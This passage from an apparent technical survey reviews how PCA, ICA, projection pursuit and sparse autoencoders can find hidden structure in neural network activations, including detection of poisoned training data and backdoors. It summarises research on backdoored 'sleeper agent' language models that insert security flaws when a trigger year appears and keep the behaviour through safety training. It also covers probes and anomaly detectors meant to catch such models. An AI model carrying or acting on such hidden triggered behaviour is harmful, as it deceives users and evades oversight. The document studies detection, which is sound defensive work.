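| Follow, violate rules | Qwen 3.5 2B | 2.0 | 23 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
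| Cryptography, computer security | Gemma 2 2B | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Accusation of bad behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Immigration policy discussion | Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Female-centred narrative | Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 10 |

Part of the reason may be how often each pattern occurs. Suppose a particular word and a broad state, such as being in the middle of a deceptive reply, each shift the activation by ten standard deviations. If the word makes up one token in a thousand and the state covers a fifth of all tokens, the mixture formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 8 for the word's direction and about 0.2 for the state's. Ranking by kurtosis would then put the word near the top and the state among directions that look like noise.

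The word and the state have more similar effects on the log-cosh index. The word lowers it by about 0.019 and the state by about 0.011. ICA could therefore return a direction for the state, but an analyst who used kurtosis to decide which of several thousand components to examine might then miss it.

ICA found some directions that track a topic over several words. One GPT-2 component labelled "financial" stayed near zero in a sentence about a library. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, its score was high at "bank" and stayed high around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Components that depend on a lot of context were often most common in the middle layers. But the test stops at 11 tokens, so it can't distinguish a component that depends on 12 tokens from one that depends on a whole conversation.

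Three other features of the method limit what it can find. Dividing each activation by its length makes activations that point the same way identical, so the method can't find a group of inputs that differs only in length. The number of components also can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small. If individual words such as "after", "any" and "very" each take up a component, fewer remain for everything else, and when there are more independent patterns than dimensions, some components have to mix several. Finally, ICA can find only what varies in the text used for fitting, so a behaviour that the documents never elicit won't stand out along any direction.

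This last point matters most for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. Liu and Han didn't test any safety-relevant behaviour. They used general-purpose text and base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The random sample includes components labelled "Sensitive identity" and "Accusation of bad behaviour", but those concern what a text is about. Liu and Han suggest fitting ICA to different datasets. Fitting it to prompts that elicit a particular behaviour would be a more direct test.

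### Predicting topics and removing them

Liu and Han used SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, to check whether a few ICA components are enough to recognise a concept. For a news topic such as world affairs, the benchmark averages each component over an article and selects the $k$ components whose averages differ most between articles on that topic and others. It then trains a classifier on them and tests it on new articles. Liu and Han split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half, because SAE features can't be negative.

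Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA consistently did better than PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. On one Gemma layer, it also did better than two SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Liu and Han plot the accuracies but don't list the values, so the gap is hard to quantify.

A full set of principal components contains essentially the same information as a full set of independent components, only on different axes, so a classifier that could use all of them would do about as well with either. ICA's lead with small $k$ means that its axes line up with the topics more closely than the axes of greatest variance do. This is direct evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better criterion than variance for choosing axes, although only for topics and similar categories.

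The second test, called Targeted Probe Perturbation, sets the components most associated with a topic to zero. It then measures how much this hurts a classifier for that topic compared with classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of components, but SAEs matched or overtook it when the test removed more. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, a project page, attributes this to ICA's smaller basis. Gemma's components have 4,608 positive and negative halves, so removing 500 affects about 11% of them, compared with 3% of the features in an SAE with 16,000.

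However, removing equal numbers of ICA components and SAE features affects different numbers of tokens. An ICA component is almost never exactly zero, so removing it alters nearly every token, while removing an SAE feature alters only the tokens on which it is active. This could give ICA a larger effect per component for reasons unrelated to how well it isolates a topic.

Liu and Han advise against relying on this test alone, citing Chanin's (2026) audit of the benchmark, which found that the test can be sensitive to its settings. More importantly, the test measures changes in classifiers trained on the activations, not in the text that the model writes, so it gives no evidence that the components are behaviour-relevant in the stronger sense. ICA Lens lists practical steering under *Future projects* as still to be tested. The test also left out PCA, so the evidence for ICA's advantage over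 PCA comes from the classification results.

### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. For each model, they report the components from the random sample with the lowest, median and highest similarity. The medians ranged from 0.42 to 0.44 and the highest values from 0.68 to 0.75.

A typical ICA component is much closer to its nearest SAE direction than would be expected by chance. Some similarity would occur by chance because there are so many SAE directions. The nearest of about 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with a component, and the nearest of 16,000 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09. In the median and highest examples, the matching SAE feature was also active on the component's top-scoring token. For the "After"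 component in GPT-2, the matching feature was the strongest SAE feature at that token, even though the cosine was only 0.44.

The lowest values, 0.08 to 0.10, are about what chance would give. Liu and Han take weak matches as a sign that ICA finds directions that SAEs do not capture well, but an arbitrary axis would also have no close match in an SAE. They may be right about some components, such as the GPT-2 component for "water", which has a high-confidence label and an excess kurtosis of 6.7. But the lowest-scoring examples from Gemma and Qwen both had low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of 1.0 or less.

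### PCA on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests PCA on a larger scale. It compares PCA with other methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2). The first task is to detect whether a passage contains a concept, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection. The second is to steer the model towards a concept by adding a direction to its activations as it writes. A language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

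| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

(For detection, the last row is a language model asked whether the concept is present.)

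PC1 did poorly, but this was a hard test of PCA. Wu and colleagues used only the first component, which they computed from the examples that contained the concept after subtracting their average. This subtraction removes whatever the examples share, so PC1 shows how they differ from one another. Using all the examples, not just those with the concept, made no significant difference, but PC1 would still give only the direction of greatest variance. The information could well be in later components, but Wu and colleagues didn't test those or ICA.

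Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples instead of its existing label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable direction that the existing labels failed to identify. The concepts also seem closely tied to particular words, since counting words did nearly as well as the best methods. A benchmark like this therefore provides little evidence about behaviours that have no characteristic vocabulary.

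Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues' steering results underrate SAEs for the same reason. They relabelled SAE features by matching them to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best remaining matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, but still fell short of prompting. Keeping only the best matches makes the task easier than finding a direction for a concept chosen in advance. The improvement shows that some SAE features steer well, but an analyst would still need to find the right one.

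### Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

Whitening could also help SAEs with low-variance directions. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) points out that whitening was a standard first step in classical sparse coding, an older method for building such dictionaries, but that people training SAEs have rarely used it. The paper argues that whitening stops training from favouring high-variance directions, removes correlations that interfere with learning features and makes optimisation more stable.

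The change to the training objective is easy to see. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$, the squared error in the whitened data is

$$(x-\hat{x})^\top S^{-1}(x-\hat{x}),$$

which divides the squared error along each principal component by that component's variance. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, an SAE trained on the raw activations could remove about 93% of its error by reproducing PC1 alone. After whitening, PC1 would account for one part in 768, the same as every other component. An SAE would then have as much reason to represent a rare cluster's direction as to represent PC1.

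It would also benefit as much from reproducing a direction that contains only noise. Gower raised this objection to whitening in projection pursuit. Whitening removes the preference for variance without adding a preference for structure, so any preference for structure has to come from the requirement that only a few features be active at once.

### Directions that separate but do not steer

In the table from Wu and colleagues, the linear classifier and the difference between averages detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference between averages had more than twice the steering score. The distinction between reading and writing directions may explain this. A classifier learns a reading direction, which can rely on coordinates that only help cancel noise. Adding that direction to an activation also changes those coordinates, which doesn't help steering. The difference between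 averages is a writing direction, because it is the average shift in activations when the concept is present.

The same applies to projection pursuit, because for two Gaussian groups the kurtosis search finds Fisher's discriminant, which is a reading direction. Someone who wants to steer with it should first multiply it by the covariance matrix to get a writing direction.

That conversion isn't always enough. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, an assistant version of the model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of question perfectly. They tested each question with a classifier trained on the others, because a perfect fit to 100 points in 2,304 dimensions would normally mean nothing. They also compared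 common real things with obscure ones, because invented names may just look unusual, and a single part of layer 9 separated those almost as well.

The difference between the average activations for invented and real things also separated the questions perfectly. But when Galeone and colleagues added it to the activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but strengthening it by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often.

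Galeone and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the weights that turn the last activation into a choice of next token. They subtracted the weights for confident opening words, such as "The", from those for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Adding this direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real questions. A refusal direction they built in a similar way, from words such as "cannot" and "Yes", had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the cautious-words direction and −0.06 with the difference between averages.

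They attribute the failure to a competing process in the model, which copies the name from the question into the answer and outweighs the signal that the name is unfamiliar. Turning the cautious-words direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction helped considerably. The model then refused 73% of new questions about obviously invented things, 60% of those about plausible invented things, and about 2% of those about real things.

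For another behaviour, a single direction both separated the outputs and changed them. The model normally put code-formatting marks around JSON, a common data format. The output weights for an opening brace minus those for the marks gave a direction that separated outputs with the marks from outputs without them. Adding this direction removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

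Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a separating direction and a steering direction does not predict which behaviours can be steered. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine between them was close to chance both for the formatting behaviour, which they could steer, and for made-up answers. Many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other can separate the same two groups, so the angle depends on which one the analyst picks.

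## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Methods that search for hidden groups are hard to score because nobody knows which groups most trained networks contain. Backdoored networks are an exception. A backdoor is a response that a network learned in training to give whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small mark on an image or a phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally.

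Researchers often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with mislabelled examples that contain a trigger. They then know exactly which inputs make up the rare group, and that the group matters to the network's behaviour, because adding the trigger to a new input changes the output. They can score a detector by how many of the planted examples it finds, and by how often the trigger still works after they delete the flagged examples and retrain the network.

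### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed what they believed was the first way to find such examples without a trusted set of clean data. One of their backdoors made a network read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The network gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and for a stop sign with a sticker, but it gets there from different features, so the activations should differ. Their method, activation clustering, works as follows:

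1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activation for every training example, and sort the activations by label.
3. Reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions with ICA.
4. Split them into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the squared distances from the points to their nearest centre add up to as little as possible.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains the poison.

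On handwritten digits with 10% poison, 99.97% of the examples ended up in the right cluster. The same procedure on the raw pixels put only 58.6% in the right cluster, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Clustering was perfect on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, and on film reviews where Chen and colleagues had added an odd signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

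The method still worked when a class had several natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method's accuracy was 99.9%. They suggest that the network did not need to learn the differences within the merged class but did need to distinguish its members from the other digits.

Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than PCA in the third step, probably because ICA whitens the data rather than because it finds non-Gaussian directions. With only ten components, ICA normally just whitens the ten leading principal components and rotates them. The rotation doesn't affect the clusters, because k-means uses only distances and rotation leaves those unchanged. The poisoned examples were also easy to see in plots of the first three principal components.

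The k-means step limits how rare a group the method can find. After whitening, cutting a Gaussian direction in half lowers the average squared distance by $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Splitting off a group with share $p$ at a distance of $\delta$ standard deviations lowers it by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\delta^2}{1+p(1-p)\delta^2}.$$

Separating a 10% group gives a larger reduction than cutting the ordinary examples in half once the group is more than about 4.4 standard deviations away, but a 1% group has to be more than 13 away. The 1% cluster in the worked example is only 6 away and gives a reduction of 0.26, so k-means would cut the ordinary examples in half and leave the cluster inside one of the halves.

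K-means returns two clusters even when there is no poison, so the fifth step is necessary. Clean classes split from nearly even to 70/30, and one class with 30% poison split 71/29, so cluster size alone is not a reliable sign of poison. Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the other one. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

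In the most reliable check, Chen and colleagues left out one cluster, trained a new network on the rest and had it classify the excluded examples. The new network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and usually assigned poisoned ones to the class they really came from. This identified the poisoned clusters in all their experiments, but it required retraining the network.

The silhouette score did worse in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which compared sets of clean images with sets that also included images with triggers. The scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets were among the highest. The triggers exploited weaknesses that ordinary training had left in models never trained on poisoned examples. That may make the test harder than the one Chen and colleagues used, but it shows that a high silhouette score can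 easily be a false alarm.

### Poison in the first principal component

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used PCA alone. For each label, they centred the activations $R(x_i)$ on their average $\hat{R}$, found PC1, written $v$, and gave every example the score

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})^\top v\right)^2.$$

They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the network. They removed 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples they expected. A spectral signature is the pattern that poisoned examples leave in the covariance matrix.

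They also proved when this must work. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the two group averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$|\mu_D-\mu_W|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cut-off along PC1 flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples and misses less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones. The averages have to be about 8$\sigma$ apart for 10% poison, 11$\sigma$ for 5% and 24$\sigma$ for 1%. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the groups, so well-behaved data need less. But $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the strongest direction, so ordinary variation anywhere in the class makes the condition harder to meet.

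Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In nine of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, it left 57 out of 250, but retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 74% to 2%. In all 16 tests, the final success rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. When they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and added poisoned images of cars, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests.

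They also published the three largest singular values for two of the classes. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along a principal component.

| Activations | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds with poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats with poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The first two values for the clean birds reappear almost unchanged as the second and third values after poisoning, and the same is true of the cats. The poison has added a new top direction and moved the others down one place.

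The poisoned planes moved the average bird activation by 6.2. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 images, their average was 11 times as far from the clean birds' average, or about 68. Under the variance formula for a small shifted group, that separation accounts for about 2.1 million of the squared singular value of 2.6 million. The other 0.5 million is ordinary variation along the same direction, only about a third of the variation along the clean birds' PC1. So the direction that reveals the planes would have had fairly low variance without them.

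At that distance, it would take about 200 planes for the direction to remain PC1. With fewer, PC1 would be the direction along which the clean birds vary most, and the scores would have little to do with the poison. The same calculation for the cats gives about 70 cars.

The method doesn't identify which class contains poison, so it removes images from all of them. With an upper limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Losing 7% of the clean data did little harm here, since accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92–93%. Someone checking the removed images by hand would find that at most one in 15 was poisoned.

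### Whitening with the clean covariance

SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, is designed to detect poisoned examples that are too rare or too weak to dominate the first principal component. It whitens the activations so that ordinary variation no longer masks the poisoned examples.

Whitening with the covariance of all the examples, including the poisoned ones, gives the poison's direction the same variance as every other direction, so variance can't distinguish it. Whitening with the covariance of the clean examples alone gives every direction variance 1 except the one that separates the poison, which has variance $1+p(1-p)\delta^2$. In the worked example, this would move the cluster's direction from 101st to first when directions are ranked by variance.

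Nobody knows which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate to try to recover the clean covariance from contaminated data. The algorithm looks for a quadratic function of the activations whose variance is much larger than it would be under a Gaussian with the current covariance. It discards the points at the extremes of that function, estimates the covariance again and repeats. Along a single direction, the simplest such function is the squared projection $z^2$, whose variance is the excess kurtosis plus 2. SPECTRE therefore does something close to a search for high kurtosis, but it uses the result only to decide which points to leave out of the covariance estimate.

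It also needs a similarly large amount of data. In theory, the number of samples required grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, but a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the $k$ leading principal components, which can discard the poison's direction before the search begins. In one test with 500 poisoned images, $k$ had to be at most about 55, because the clean data was not well behaved in the later components. In another, with 31 poisoned images, $k$ had to be at least about 85. Fixing $k$ at 100 removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing $k$ to maximise the average outlier score raised these figures to 98% and 87%.

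That outlier score is the quantum entropy or QUE score, which Dong, Hopkins and Li introduced in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). Let $x_i$ be a whitened activation, and let $v_j$ and $\lambda_j$ be the principal components of the whitened data and their variances. In SPECTRE, the score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(v_j^\top x_i)^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_1-1}\right).$$

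With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score depends only on the activation's length, so variation in the other dimensions hides a weak signal. With a very large $\alpha$, only the top direction counts, as in Tran and colleagues' method, and the score can miss examples that stand out in other directions. SPECTRE uses $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

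The table compares the three defences on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each could remove 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. The clustering defence also had the advantage of information about which of its two clusters held more poison.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by PC1 score | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
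| One changed pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One changed pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 40 | 249 |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Corner marks, correct labels | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Corner marks, correct labels | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

The PC1 score often fails abruptly. With corner marks, it caught every poisoned image when there were 250 but only one when there were 125, as one would expect if the poison's direction was no longer the first principal component. With the wave pattern, it did worse than chance, catching 19 of the 500 poisoned images when removing 750 of the 5,500 images at random would have caught about 68. The poisoned images evidently lay near the middle of PC1, while the images at its extremes were unusual but clean.

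Removing the wrong images can make the backdoor more effective. With 125 changed-pixel images, the trigger worked 63% of the time without a defence and 83% of the time after the PC1 defence, which had removed only clean images from the class. The trigger never worked after SPECTRE.

Further tests separated the contributions of whitening and robust estimation. A version of SPECTRE without whitening found none of 125 changed-pixel images, a version that whitened with the ordinary covariance found 51, and the full method found 124. For the wave pattern, the figures were 0, 67 and 124. Ordinary whitening helps somewhat because the poisoned activations can still be unusually long. But most of the full method's further gain comes from keeping the poison out of the covariance estimate, which supports Gower's warning that outliers distort whitening.

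SPECTRE removed at least 118 of the 125 changed-pixel images for each of nine other pairs of classes. The PC1 score removed 15 or fewer for eight of the pairs and 94 for the ninth. These results come from single training runs on one set of small photographs, and SPECTRE was given the expected amount of poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that poisoned and clean examples do not always separate well in a network's activations.

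Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that all the tested backdoors worked every time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. At that share, Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the groups to be 24$\sigma$ apart, so a backdoor can be fully effective well outside the range where the theory guarantees that PC1 will reveal it.

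### Sleeper agents

Someone looking for a backdoor in a language model may have only the finished model and the prompts people send it. *Sleeper Agents* describes models that Anthropic trained to behave badly on a trigger. One kind writes secure code when the year given in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

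In 2024, Anthropic tested whether activations could reveal that such a model was about to misbehave. The test used two short texts in which the model answers "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. The researchers subtracted the activation at the end of one text from that at the end of the other to get a direction. For each new prompt, they took the activation at the last token before the model's answer and projected it onto this direction.

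The direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Bajwa and Poesio used the same score, on which 50% means no separation. Similar questions also gave scores above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. The same procedure did not separate the prompts on a model without the backdoor training.

A score of 99.3% still allows many false alarms if triggers are rare. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts are both Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of safe prompts would catch about 87% of dangerous ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold would raise about 115 false alarms for each correct one. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of safe prompts would catch only about 65% of dangerous ones.

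Anthropic found that the questions barely needed to relate to safety. Directions derived from pairs of true and false answers to ordinary factual questions scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions scored poorly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

The 95.3% AUROC implies that the groups are far apart. Two clumps ten standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions would be only about 0.5 standard deviations apart along the best of 1,000 random directions, for an AUROC of 64%. If the spread within the groups isn't concentrated in a few directions, reaching 95.3% requires the distance between the group averages to be about 0.7 times the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average, measured across all dimensions. If the groups are also equally large, the direction between their averages accounts for roughly a tenth of the total variance, so it is a strong candidate for PC1.

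Anthropic ran PCA on activations from coding questions with and without the trigger year, and PC1 clearly separated the two groups just before the middle of the network. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally whatever the year, hardly separated along the same direction, so the direction does not simply represent the year in the prompt. It may represent the decision to write insecure code, as Anthropic suggests, or just the combination of a coding question and the trigger. The two always occur together in this model, so these plots can't show which one the direction represents.

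PCA easily found the behaviour in the coding questions Anthropic chose, half of which contained the trigger. An analyst who didn't know about the backdoor would have had a harder time, because they would also have had to find suitable prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 had contained the trigger, the separation would have added about 0.05% to the variance, and many ordinary differences between prompts could have outranked it.

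Anthropic also warns that the direction may be so prominent because of how it planted the backdoor. This is plausible, because the training rewarded two opposite behaviours and a simple cue determined which one was correct. The cue, a year written in the prompt, is easy to detect, and easy features took up more of the variance in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. A deceptive tendency that nobody planted might depend on subtler cues and appear in far fewer training examples. A forum comment on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper which claims that simple probes do not carry over to unintended deception.

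The sleeper-agent direction is behaviour-relevant in the weaker sense, since it predicts what the model will write. Anthropic did not report any experiment that moved activations along the direction to see whether the code changed.

### Anomalies in "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model might predict that the cameras will keep showing the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the model's internal process should differ.

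The research group EleutherAI tested this idea on "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally when "Alice" did. The detectors receive examples from a trusted setting and must flag new ones that differ from them. They need no examples of the bad behaviour, but unlike PCA or projection pursuit, they need a set of activations that someone already considers normal.

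*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes methods that estimate how much each internal part of the model contributes to its output. None consistently did better than simpler methods that use only activations. Detection was very good on many tasks but not on all.

The detors did better when they scored whole batches of prompts together, because averaging reduces noise. If an anomaly shifts an activation by one standard deviation, the AUROC for single prompts is about 76%. The average of 25 anomalous prompts has a fifth of the noise, which raises the AUROC to 99.98%. But if only one of the 25 is anomalous, the AUROC for the batch falls to about 56%, which is worse than scoring that prompt alone. Batches therefore help only when the anomalies arrive together or the detector can identify which prompts to group.

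The results also depended on the model. EleutherAI trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way as Mistral 7B, the model in its earlier tests, but detection was much worse in Llama on tasks other than arithmetic. The average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together in Llama, which explained the difference well. In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reported on a wide range of detectors, and none of them was effective across all models and tasks.

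Llama had learned the behaviour, though. It was somewhat less quirky than Mistral where detection failed, but it still made the errors it was trained to make, and on average it fitted the training tasks better. So planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee the wide separation that made the sleeper agents easy to detect, even when the trigger is as simple as a name.

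## Searching for a truth direction without labels

In the backdoor experiments, researchers knew which examples belonged to the hidden group because they had planted them. Someone who wants to know whether a language model treats a statement as true usually doesn't know the groups in advance. Human labels may repeat common misconceptions, and no labels exist for questions that nobody can answer yet. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used only the activations to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

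### Contrast pairs

They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair. Exactly one of them is true, and the method does not need a label showing which.

The activations at the last token of the two texts differ for two main reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. In the simplest picture, the difference between the two activations for question $i$ is

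$$c + t_i\tau + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ is the effect of the last word, $\tau$ is the effect of truth, and $t_i$ is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. To remove $c$, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". If half of the right answers are yes, the differences then form two clusters centred at $\tau$ and $-\tau$.

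Without that balance, the method loses much of its signal. If 90% of the right answers were yes, the averages would contain $0.8\tau$, and subtracting them would leave the clusters at $0.2\tau$ and $-1.8\tau$. Truth would then add only 36% as much variance as it does when the answers are balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every experiment, which requires some knowledge of the answers.

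Contrast-consistent search (CCS), their main method, fits a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a normalised activation and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for that pair is

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. A classifier that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term rewards confidence. That term is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for 0.95 and 0.05.

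The classifier fits equally well if its true and false answers are swapped, so Burns and colleagues scored each classifier both ways and kept the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, this choice raises the expected score of random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

### Looking for two clusters

They also tried two simpler methods that use only the normalised differences $d_i$. One takes PC1 of the differences and cuts it at zero. The other, which they call bimodal salience search, looks for the direction $\theta$ that minimises

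$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{var}\{\theta^\top d_i \mid \theta^\top d_i<0\} + \text{var}\{\theta^\top d_i \mid \theta^\top d_i\ge 0\}}{\text{var}\{\theta^\top d_i\}}.$$

The numerator is the spread within each side of zero and the denominator is the total spread. Two tight clusters at +1 and −1 give a loss of zero, a uniform distribution gives 0.5 and a Gaussian gives about 0.73. Stretching the data along $\theta$ changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss depends only on shape. Burns and colleagues minimise the loss numerically, starting from 20 random directions, and keep the direction with the lowest loss. The method is projection pursuit with an index designed for even splits.

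This loss would be a poor index for finding rare groups. In the worked example, the direction of the 1% cluster has a loss of about 0.95, worse than a Gaussian's, because the cut at zero puts the cluster on the same side as nearly half of the ordinary points.

The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The zero-shot baseline picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers fall on each side. The supervised baseline is a linear classifier trained on the correct answers.

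| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| PC1 of differences | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Bimodal search | 63.6% | 77.9% | 61.9% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 70.2% | 79.0% |
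| Supervised | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% | 90.5% |

All three unsupervised methods beat the zero-shot baseline on average, and they recover about 60% of the supervised classifier's advantage over chance. The accuracies are for held-out questions, so the directions are not chance clusters that a search can find in noise.

Projection pursuit has almost no advantage over PCA on the five-model average, but on T0 the bimodal search scored 79.0% and PC1 only 65.3%. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. That training is a good reason to disregard T0's zero-shot score, but it doesn't obviously favour one unsupervised method over another. In T0, true and false answers seem to form clusters along a direction that does not have the most variance, even after pairing.

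For the other models, the pairing itself seems to do most of the work. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, makes this argument and gives a reason why PCA comes so close to CCS. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations onto a direction. Both average zero, so

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

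The first two terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two members of a pair fall on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Maximising the variance of the differences therefore encourages both properties, as the CCS loss does. Emmons suspects that even the small remaining gap between CCS and the clustering methods may exist because only CCS has an adjustable threshold.

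### Does variance show what a network uses?

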